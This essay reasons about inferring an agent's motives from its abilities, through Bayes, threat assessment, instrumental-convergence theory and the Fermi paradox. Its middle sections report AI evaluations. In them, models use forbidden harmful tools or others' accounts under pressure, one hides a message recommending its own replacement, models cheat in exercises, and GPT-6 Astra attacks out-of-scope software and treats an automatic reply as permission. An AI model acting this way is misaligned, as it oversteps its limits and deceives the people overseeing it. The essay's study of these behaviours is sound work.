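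Under this description, how strongly a process steers is still separate from where it steers, since the friend could have driven just as skilfully to the beach. But the description also suggests how an observer can learn about the target. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any of the ways to arrange a Corolla's atoms would make a working car, so when you see a Corolla, you can infer that whatever produced it was aiming at a vehicle. An ability can support the same kind of inference if an agent probably wouldn't have it unless something had aimed at it.

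### When ability is evidence

Many abilities exist because somebody wanted what those abilities produce. People become good at the violin by practising, and few practise for ten years unless they want to play. So ability and motive can often occur together, even though neither logically requires the other.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an ability should change our minds. Let X be some outcome, and let A be the ability to produce it. The probability that an agent with the ability prioritises X is

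P(prioritises X | A) = P(A | prioritises X) × P(prioritises X) / P(A)

where P(A) is the share of all agents that have the ability.

Suppose that 1 per cent of agents prioritise X, and that 90 per cent of those agents can produce it, as can 80 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 agents, 100 prioritise X, and 90 of them can produce it. Of the 9,900 who don't prioritise X, 7,920 can produce it. So 90 of the 8,010 agents who can produce X prioritise it. Learning that an agent can produce X therefore raises the probability that it prioritises X only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

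If only 1 per cent of the second group have the ability, 90 agents who prioritise X have it and so do 99 others. The chance that an agent with the ability prioritises X is then 90 in 189, or about 48 per cent.

| Ability | Found in agents that prioritise X | Found in other agents | Chance of the priority, given the ability | Chance of the priority, without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
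| Specialised | 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |

The ability is equally common among agents that prioritise X in both cases, but how common it is among other agents differs. An ability that is useful for many purposes will be common among agents with many different priorities, so it is weak evidence of which priority an agent has. In the first case, even if every agent that prioritised X had the ability, the figure would rise only to about 1.2 per cent.

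The chance that an agent prioritises X also depends on how common that priority is to begin with. If only one agent in a thousand prioritised X, an agent with the specialised ability would still have only about an 8 per cent chance of prioritising it.

A superintelligence's ability to make a city-sized cheesecake is presumably a general one. It comes from being good at engineering and logistics, which would help with almost any large project. An agent that had bred cows for cream cheese and developed an oven two miles wide would be another matter. The ability to settle other stars may also be fairly general. A civilisation could have plentiful energy and reliable self-repairing machines for reasons that had nothing to do with space, and find that together they made expansion possible. If so, learning that it could expand should hardly raise our estimate that it cares most about expanding.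 A set of skills that was useful only for settling distant planets would be better evidence. (No one knows the real percentages for civilisations, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning.)

Even a specialised ability can mislead us about what an agent wants, because the purpose behind it may be someone else's. A chess program's skill shows that its programmers wanted it to win, and a sniffer dog's training shows what the police want. Some abilities also serve more than one purpose, such as opening locks, which both locksmiths and burglars do. Others are by-products, as when companies trained early language models to predict text and found that the models could also translate and write code.

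Bostrom likewise suggests predicting a superintelligence's motives from its origins. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, unless the copying or later changes corrupt them. In both cases, the agent's level of ability adds little evidence about its motives. Bostrom also suggests looking for means that would help with almost any goal, which the next section covers.

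### Capability times intent

Governments have the same problem with rival states. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat one state perceives from another is its estimate of the other's capability multiplied by its estimate of the other's intent. This closely resembles the cheesecake calculation in the first section. In 1995 another political scientist, Alexander Wendt, observed that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

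Some realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think states should judge their rivals by capability. John Mearsheimer argues that a government can never be certain of another's intentions, which can change quickly. A friendly neighbour may have a hostile government in ten years, and by then it may be too late to start building an army.

Preparing for what an agent could do needn't involve the cheesecake fallacy. Suppose an invasion would cause a country 1,000 units of loss, and it could prevent the invasion by buying defences priced at the equivalent of 5 units. If the chance of invasion is even 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 units, so the defences are worth buying. The government can buy them and still expect no invasion. It would commit the fallacy if it concluded, just from its neighbour's ability to invade, that the neighbour would do so.

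The realist also makes an assumption about intent, which is that hostility is never extremely unlikely. If the chance of it were one in a million, the defences the realist recommends would be a waste of money, however large the neighbour's army. Weapons may be poor evidence of hostile intent, because a state that only wanted to defend itself might buy many of the same ones.

### Testing what AI systems tend to do

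In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) note that we judge how dangerous people are by their intent as well as their capabilities, and propose judging AI models the same way. Most safety tests had measured what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that such tests face a difficulty because having a capability (competence) differs from displaying it (performance). A model that fails a test may lack the capability, or may have it but not display it.

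Testing for propensity, or how often a system does something under given conditions, raises the opposite difficulty. A model may fail to do something harmful only because it lacks the skill. Sehwag and colleagues try to remove the effect of skill by giving each model two simulated tools that do the same job, one safe and one harmful. Their benchmark has 5,874 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They tell the model that both tools achieve the objective and warn it not to use the harmful one, then add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

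Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. When the researchers gave harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, even though the new names did not make the model more capable.

These scores come from an unusual test in which the safe tool returns an error message whenever the model uses it correctly. The test therefore measures how readily a model turns to a forbidden method when the permitted one keeps failing. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave models an official method that usually worked. In one of their seven tasks, the model has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It can request priority through its own account or take the forbidden shortcut of using someone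 else's account with higher privileges. The researchers recorded separately whether the model finished the job and whether it took the shortcut, so that they wouldn't mistake success for good behaviour or good behaviour for success.

The researchers ran each of ten models three times on all eight versions of each task. The models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those. When the researchers blocked the official method, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points from the baseline. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The tasks differ too much from those in *PropensityBench* for a direct comparison, but the effect of blocking the official method suggests one reason for the higher scores there.

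Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In a common model of ability, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is its ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply two such curves:

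P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A scales the result so that the highest chance is 1. The curves are also steeper when the limits are close together. For example, a system can choose a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1 per cent chance, so both win less on average than a system that takes the 50 per cent chance. If there is no upper limit, the second curve drops out and the formula becomes the one for ability, so in this model an ability behaves like a propensity that a system can't have too much of.

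In one study, researchers used easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a model's leanings and not a lack of skill. Measurements on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and ability together predicted it better than either did alone. However, the researchers used prompts to push the models toward each extreme. The results show that a leaning can be measured, but they are weaker evidence of what models lean toward without such prompts. The study covered only four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red or blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides materials for further studies of the same kind.

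Capability could still be evidence of what a model will do if more capable models had different propensities from weaker ones. The results so far are mixed. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was "largely decoupled" from its propensity for harmful choices. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) examined the question on a much larger scale at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Their paper, *Propensity Inference*, uses over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

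They varied 12 features of these settings. Six, such as a threat to replace the AI, were strategic, meaning they affected whether breaking the rules would serve some goal. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, were not. The two groups explained about the same amount of the rule-breaking, and the strategic group did not change in importance as models became more capable. There was some evidence that more capable models responded more to a conflict between their goals and people's, though this varied a lot between models.

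The researchers focus on how much each feature changes the odds of rule-breaking, because these changes help distinguish between explanations. For example, a model that resists being shut down may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the test may be one that could manipulate it into doing almost anything. The researchers can help tell these apart by checking whether the model behaves differently when nothing threatens it. They also avoid the word "misaligned", since a model may break a rule for reasons other than having different values from ours. The models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions of the settings, and the researchers had to change the settings until the models did, so the raw rates are weak evidence of how often models break rules in ordinary use.

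AISI has also measured how often models cheat in cybersecurity exercises. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, three successive OpenAI models cheated at similar rates: GPT-5.4 in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. The rate doesn't rise steadily.

### Skill or inclination?

In a later AISI test, the rate did rise from model to model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models in simulated security exercises, each with a target that the model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model instead attacked software outside the exercise to try to reach the target through it. Other AI models simulated everything that happened, so no one was harmed.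 The researchers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

AISI announced the results on 28 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios.

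Astra may have been more inclined to attack than Sol, but it may also have been better at completing an attack. A complete attack took several steps, and Souly and colleagues report that models sometimes got stuck at an early one until the run ended. A model that got stuck would count the same as one that never tried, because neither completed an attack.

Other tests show that Astra is much more skilled than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent for Astra on long security scenarios, against 27 per cent for Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run on a harder simulated network, while Sol succeeded in none.

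In AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol. If the two models had tried equally often, Astra would have had to be 4.6 times as likely to finish an attack once it began. In Irregular's scenarios, Astra was about 2.2 times as likely to succeed. If that ratio also held in AISI's simulation, Astra must have tried about twice as often as Sol, and the gap would reflect both skill and inclination. But the ratio could easily be different there, and on the hardened network the difference in skill was total, so we can't work out from the headline figures alone how much of the gap is inclination.

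Better evidence about Astra's own inclination comes from ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack in early testing. The researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The line didn't make Astra any less skilled, so the fall must have come from what it chose to do. The fall also suggests that many of the earlier attacks depended on Astra reading the original instructions as not ruling them out.

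That doesn't explain all of the attacks. Astra sometimes went ahead after classing the target as out of scope in its written reasoning. This is a small example of the system Bensinger describes in answer to Loosemore, one that works out what its instructions allow and does something else. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply was always an automatic message to use its best judgement, which Astra treated as permission in 44 per cent of runs.

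Astra's beliefs about its situation may also have played a part. It often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave the likelihood of a simulation as a reason for going ahead. It seems to have raised such doubts more often than the older models. If it attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, it might behave better outside a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this belief may explain some of the attacks, but they also saw Astra attack targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong, as when it dismissed a string as fake for having 63 characters when it actually had 64.

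OpenAI says that in its own tests, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Both results could be right, since a model can break rules less often overall but more often when an exercise is going badly and there seems to be a way out. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

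## Why might an agent expand without valuing expansion?

An agent might expand to get something else, just as the shopper picked up his car keys to get something else. Matter and energy help with most large projects, so an agent that wanted only cheesecakes might collect stars without caring about stars. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources. If the claim is true, we could supply the missing premise about motive without knowing what an agent ultimately wants. But an agent has to give something up to get resources, so it has reason to get more of them only if they are worth more to it than what it gives up.

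### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it would try to prevent that. It would also try to get more space, time, matter and usable energy, because these would help it with chess, as they would with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, the robot wants money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to rob banks. It would also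 rather get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from using them.

The robot can seek money without liking it, as long as it chooses effective means to its goal. Omohundro thinks that advanced systems would come to choose this way because inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. A system that could improve itself would find and remove such faults. Bostrom doubts that the pressure to remove them is always so strong. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs may lose little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

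Bostrom also thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Most people fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. A civilisation could expand for the same kind of reason.

### From one planet to the universe

In the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom applied the argument to space. He was mainly concerned with a *singleton*, in this case a superintelligence with no serious rivals. People often accumulate wealth to gain status, friends or influence, so you might expect a machine without these social motives to stop once it had enough resources to run its own mind.

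Bostrom disagrees, partly because advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. A singleton could use them to think faster, run for longer, make backups or build defences. It could also acquire them with little effort, because it would only have to build and launch one successful probe that could copy itself. The copies could gradually settle much of the observable universe, if nobody else lived there.

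Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet might expand, to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet and to surround it with stronger and stronger defences. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32 and that each met the specifications. Each check would be worth much less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do.

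### When more resources are worth having

For an agent that either achieves its goal or doesn't, the condition for acquiring more resources is

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₀ is the probability that it achieves the goal with what it has, p₁ is the probability with the extra resources, V is how much it values the goal, and C is what the resources cost it. The cost is in the same units as the value. It includes whatever else the agent could have done with the effort, and any damage to other things it values. Harm to other people counts only if the agent cares about them or they can make it pay.

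Suppose an agent wants one giant cheesecake, values it at 1,000, and wants nothing further once it exists. It already has a 0.999 chance of success. Settling a nearby star system would let it build a spare oven and raise that chance to 0.9999. The expected gain is 0.0009 × 1,000 = 0.9, so the agent expands only if the downsides of expanding total less than 0.9 on the same scale.

If a second star system cut the remaining chance of failure by the same factor of ten, it would be worth only 0.09, and a third only 0.009. With 0.05 subtracted for each system settled, the agent would settle two and stop. All the resources in the universe couldn't be worth more than 1 to it, a thousandth of the value of the cheesecake, because they can't make success more than certain.

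Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion therefore depends on the agent giving up less for each further expansion as the benefit falls. His self-copying probe is a reason to think it would, since the agent gives up something for the first probe and hardly anything after that. Expanding across the whole universe is then a single decision, and the agent does it if the first probe requires giving up less than 1.

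Impatience would not stop an expansion already under way. An impatient agent would care little about resources that arrive in a hundred million years, but Bostrom argues that it would care just as little about what it had to give up then. Impatience might stop an expansion from starting, though, if the agent had to give something up now and wait a long time for the benefit.

The calculation changes for an agent with an open-ended goal. If it values every cheesecake at 1,000, however many it has, a star system with material for a million more is worth a billion to it, and so is the next one. It would stay at home only if expanding left it with fewer cheesecakes.

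The difference is clearer when expansion is risky. If expansion were free but might cause a disaster that destroyed the agent before it baked anything, the one-cheesecake agent would accept at most a 0.09 per cent chance of disaster, because a higher risk would outweigh the gain from the spare oven. An agent that wants as many cheesecakes as possible, and could make 100 at home or 1,000 by expanding, would accept up to a 90 per cent chance.

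Other agents might also resist expansion. Suppose the neighbours leave an agent alone if it stays at home but may attack if it expands. Suppose also that an attack would leave the first agent with a 0.5 chance of its cheesecake and the second with material for 50 cheesecakes.

| What the agent wants | Highest chance of disaster it accepts | Highest chance of attack it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One cheesecake | 0.09% | 0.18% |
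| As many as possible | 90% | About 95% |

Small dangers are enough to keep the first agent at home. (If the neighbours were likely to attack anyway, staying at home would be less attractive and expansion might be the safer choice.)

Bostrom accepts limits of this kind. Agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack the technology to expand using few resources, or if they have equally powerful competitors. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Even a singleton might avoid some technologies, for example because it worried that they would make rebellion easier and threaten its stability. Distant colonies could raise the same worry.

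### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent can spend resources from one region in another, so they could ask when it would take resources from a region it doesn't care about.

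In the simplest example, the Bit Universe, each region contains bits set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change another bit from 0 to 1. Suppose people live in a four-bit region that the agent doesn't care about, and the agent cares about the rest of the universe, which has four bits, all set to 0. If the agent leaves the people alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits and change the other two to 1. If it burns the people's four bits, it can change all four of its own to 1.

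The general result concerns a *cheap lunch*, a plan that eventually recovers the resources it uses, as solar panels recover the energy used to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where such a plan is available, and the resources from the plan would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy includes taking resources from that region. If the agent cares somewhat about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. This is the cost condition again, with the possible damage to the region as the cost.

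The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a machine could take resources from elsewhere and still take ours. It would have reason to if the Earth's resources were worth more to it than those it would use up in taking them, and sunlight alone gives each square metre of land about ten million joules a day. The agent in their model trades with people, but only while it gains more from trade than from force.

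The reply assumes that the machine still has a use for more resources. If three of the agent's four bits are already set to 1, it needs only one unit of energy, so it has a reason to burn one of the people's bits but not the other three. The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy and stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits, and say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

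### Counting possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what would be best for agents with many different goals in the same environment. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state s as

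POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, with later rewards discounted, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

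Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. Power keeps rising with more options, to 3/4 with three and 100/101 with a hundred, but each new option adds less than the last. An agent with a hundred options would give up very little to get another, at least when its rewards have a ceiling like this.

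Their main results don't depend on random rewards. They take a set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. For example, an agent might be able to either shut itself down or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it chooses. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. In two of them, shutdown gets the 3, and a patient agent shuts itself down. In the other four, it enters the room. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open over shutting down.

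These results describe ideal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to trained systems for later work. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care a lot about the future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this conjecture and denies that the theorems establish it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that being in a good position to achieve your goals is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

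Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting argument implies that most goals favour going there, so the threat seems to have an easy solution. One objection is that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but if it is right, we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states available, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

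A civilisation that settled the galaxy could arrange it in far more ways than it could arrange one planet. If it thought most of those arrangements were about equally good, having more of them to choose from would give it little reason to expand.

Thorstad also objects that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't have his values by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. The same could be true of an AI that had learned reasonably good values. A defender can reply that the theorems are meant for cases where we don't know an agent's values. But we usually know something about where an agent came from, and that should count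 for more than the number of possible goals.

### Would a random agent seek power?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of his argument, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. She might want to calculate digits of pi, or to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even if we picked Sia's desires at random, rationality would bias her toward leaving less to chance and keeping her present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may favour preserving options, but argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

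A natural reply is that power is useful later, so Sia should gather resources first and then use them to get whatever she wants. Gallow answers that this depends on how she handles a series of choices. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is in effect making one choice. If she decides afresh at each step, we have to work out what she would do at each. He isn't confident what random desires would lead her to do in that case.

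*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers agents that make a series of choices. It treats power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and others besides. Tarsney proves that an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If, whatever the agent wants, that position also lets it improve on every lottery in the other, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some small risk to reach it.

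Gallow had warned that one could make the claim that power is useful true by definition, by taking "power" to mean the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first results are simple but thinks they still explain something. A surviving agent can do nothing, as a destroyed one must, or it can do something else, so survival usually gives an agent more power whatever it wants.

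But real choices rarely have this form, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three of the outcomes (utility 1) and dislikes the fourth (utility 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to prefer therefore depends on how easily such agents are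 satisfied.

Expansion often involves a choice between keeping what an agent has and trying to gain more. A civilisation that turns its planet into probes may gain a galaxy, but it can no longer live on that planet, and an easily satisfied civilisation may prefer to keep the planet.

Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want that power, unless getting it had serious downsides or the agent expected to do very well without it. The one-cheesecake agent expects to do very well without it, since it already has a 0.999 chance of getting everything it wants. In a world of many powerful agents, seeking power would usually be dangerous, and it would rule out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

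An agent can also have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can gain control only if another loses it.

Thorstad's objection to Bostrom depends on this kind of conflict. Bostrom says that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Thorstad treats these as two separate claims. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that AI would be a catastrophic threat only if agents pursued power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity,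 which is a much stronger claim than that they would pursue some power.

This reply works well against the chess robot but less well against expansion into empty space. Settling an uninhabited galaxy robs no one, so an agent with Thorstad's scruples could do it without violating them. It would need some other reason to hold back, such as the resources required or a wish to leave other worlds as they are.

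Other critics question the argument's concepts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's wording suggests that you promote a goal by making it more likely, but doesn't specify what alternative to compare against. A second oven might improve an agent's chances compared with doing nothing, but improve them less than hiring a better baker for the same money. The cost condition deals with this by counting the loss of the baker as part of the oven's cost, so it isn't enough that resources would help.

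Expansion across galaxies would also take a very long time, so an agent that expanded for the sake of some goal would have to keep that goal throughout. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, on the grounds that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. This may show that the agent isn't irrational after dropping the goal, but Yudkowsky's reason for refusing the murder pill applies beforehand, while the agent still has the goal and can foresee what dropping it would do.

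### Do language models seek means nobody asked for?

Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to pursue a goal at any cost because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused, saying its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. He offers this only as an illustration, and a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do when given a task. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software that it had classed as out of scope in its own reasoning.

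Experiments that give models a task are more informative, and the cost condition helps interpret them. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took more forbidden shortcuts, one of which was to borrow someone else's account, when the official method was blocked. Nobody had asked for access to that account, which was only a means of finishing the job. Blocking the official method made the shortcut much more useful, which raised p₁ − p₀, so the cost condition predicts the increase.

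The condition also predicts that the models will take more shortcuts when V increases, but telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. Perhaps the message didn't change how much they valued success, or perhaps they weren't weighing costs and benefits in this way. AISI's larger study somewhat supports the second explanation, because the features that affected whether rule-breaking would serve a goal explained only about as much of the rule-breaking as the other features did.

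A model that borrows an account to finish one job is closer to the agent that wants one cheesecake than to one that wants as many as possible. Once the deadline passes, further access is of no use for that job, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model with a never-ending goal would keep acquiring resources.

Training can also produce an agent that seeks the means for its own sake. Thorstad describes a simple game-playing agent trained to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. If an agent came to value territory the way this one valued keys, it would want more territory even when it had no use for it, so we could no longer use the cost condition to predict when it would stop.

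### Does the argument commit the cheesecake fallacy?

The cheesecake enthusiast infers what a superintelligence will make from what it could make. It comes close to the same mistake to argue that almost any agent will acquire more resources because they would help with almost any goal. That argument goes from what resources could do for the agent to what the agent will choose. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the more careful claim that suitably strategic agents would have incentives to gain power. This allows that they may have stronger reasons not to.

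Unlike the enthusiast's argument, the argument for expansion can provide a motive. A superintelligence needs land whether it wants to cover it with cheesecakes, teapots or forest. If it also chooses effective means, and the land is worth more to it than what it would give up to get it, it has a motive to take the land. An argument that establishes these premises doesn't commit the fallacy. Bostrom gives reasons for them in the case of a singleton that can build probes with few resources and has an empty universe to expand into. They are harder to establish for a civilisation with modest aims or powerful neighbours.

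Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the agent values expansion. After Bostrom's agent has made its 32 paperclips, it may put nearly all its resources into gathering more resources and checking its work. Expansion and checking could then be its priority by the definition used here, even though the agent values neither for its own sake.

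## If many civilisations could expand, would at least one do so?

It is hard to show that a particular civilisation would want to expand. But if our galaxy has held many civilisations that could expand, a single one that wanted to might have reached every star by now. According to Universe Today, the physicist Enrico Fermi allegedly asked colleagues over lunch in 1950, "Where is everybody?" Some people have concluded that there are no other civilisations. Others think there may be plenty that can't come here or don't want to.

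### The argument from silence

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if our galaxy contained other civilisations, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonised the galaxy, as we have colonised the Earth. Since they aren't here, he concluded that they don't exist.

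Hart spent much of the paper on whether extraterrestrials could have reached Earth. He calculated that a nuclear-powered ship could travel at a tenth of the speed of light if it started with about nine times its own weight in fuel. If each colony sent out its own expeditions, settlers could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species to travel between stars had set out so recently that it was still on its way.

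The physicist Frank Tipler made settlement look even easier by relying on self-copying probes, as Bostrom later did. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* explains that each probe could build the next generation from material it found on arrival. According to Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), Tipler believed the first intelligent civilisation would inevitably colonise the whole universe, in person or with such machines.

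The word "inevitably" depends on an unstated premise about motive. A later defence of Tipler, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, depends on the same premise. It claims that any technologically capable species will develop self-replicating machines, and points out that humans are developing them today. That is some evidence that other species could build the machines, but it doesn't show that they would send them to other stars. Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, sorted his critics' objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens, which roughly correspond to doubts about capacity and doubts about motive.

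### One exception is enough

Hart answered the second kind by arguing that an explanation based on motive has to work for every civilisation at every time. He imagined that the inhabitants of Vega III stayed at home in 600,000 BC because they cared only for spiritual contemplation. Their descendants a thousand years later might have cared more about space travel, and so might those a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, their love of contemplation wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon or Sirius.

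The arithmetic is on Hart's side if civilisations decide independently. If each of N civilisations has a probability p of expanding, the probability that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If each civilisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent for 100 civilisations and over 99.99 per cent for 1,000. With 1,000, we could be almost sure that at least one would expand without being able to predict which, because each is still 99 per cent likely to stay at home.

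You need evidence about a particular civilisation's motives to predict that it will expand, but to predict that at least one of a thousand will, you need only a small chance for each and a reason to think that their choices aren't all linked. Hart thought it implausible that all of 10,000 civilisations had destroyed themselves. Among 10,000 independent civilisations, the chance that none expanded would reach 50 per cent only if each had less than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of expanding.

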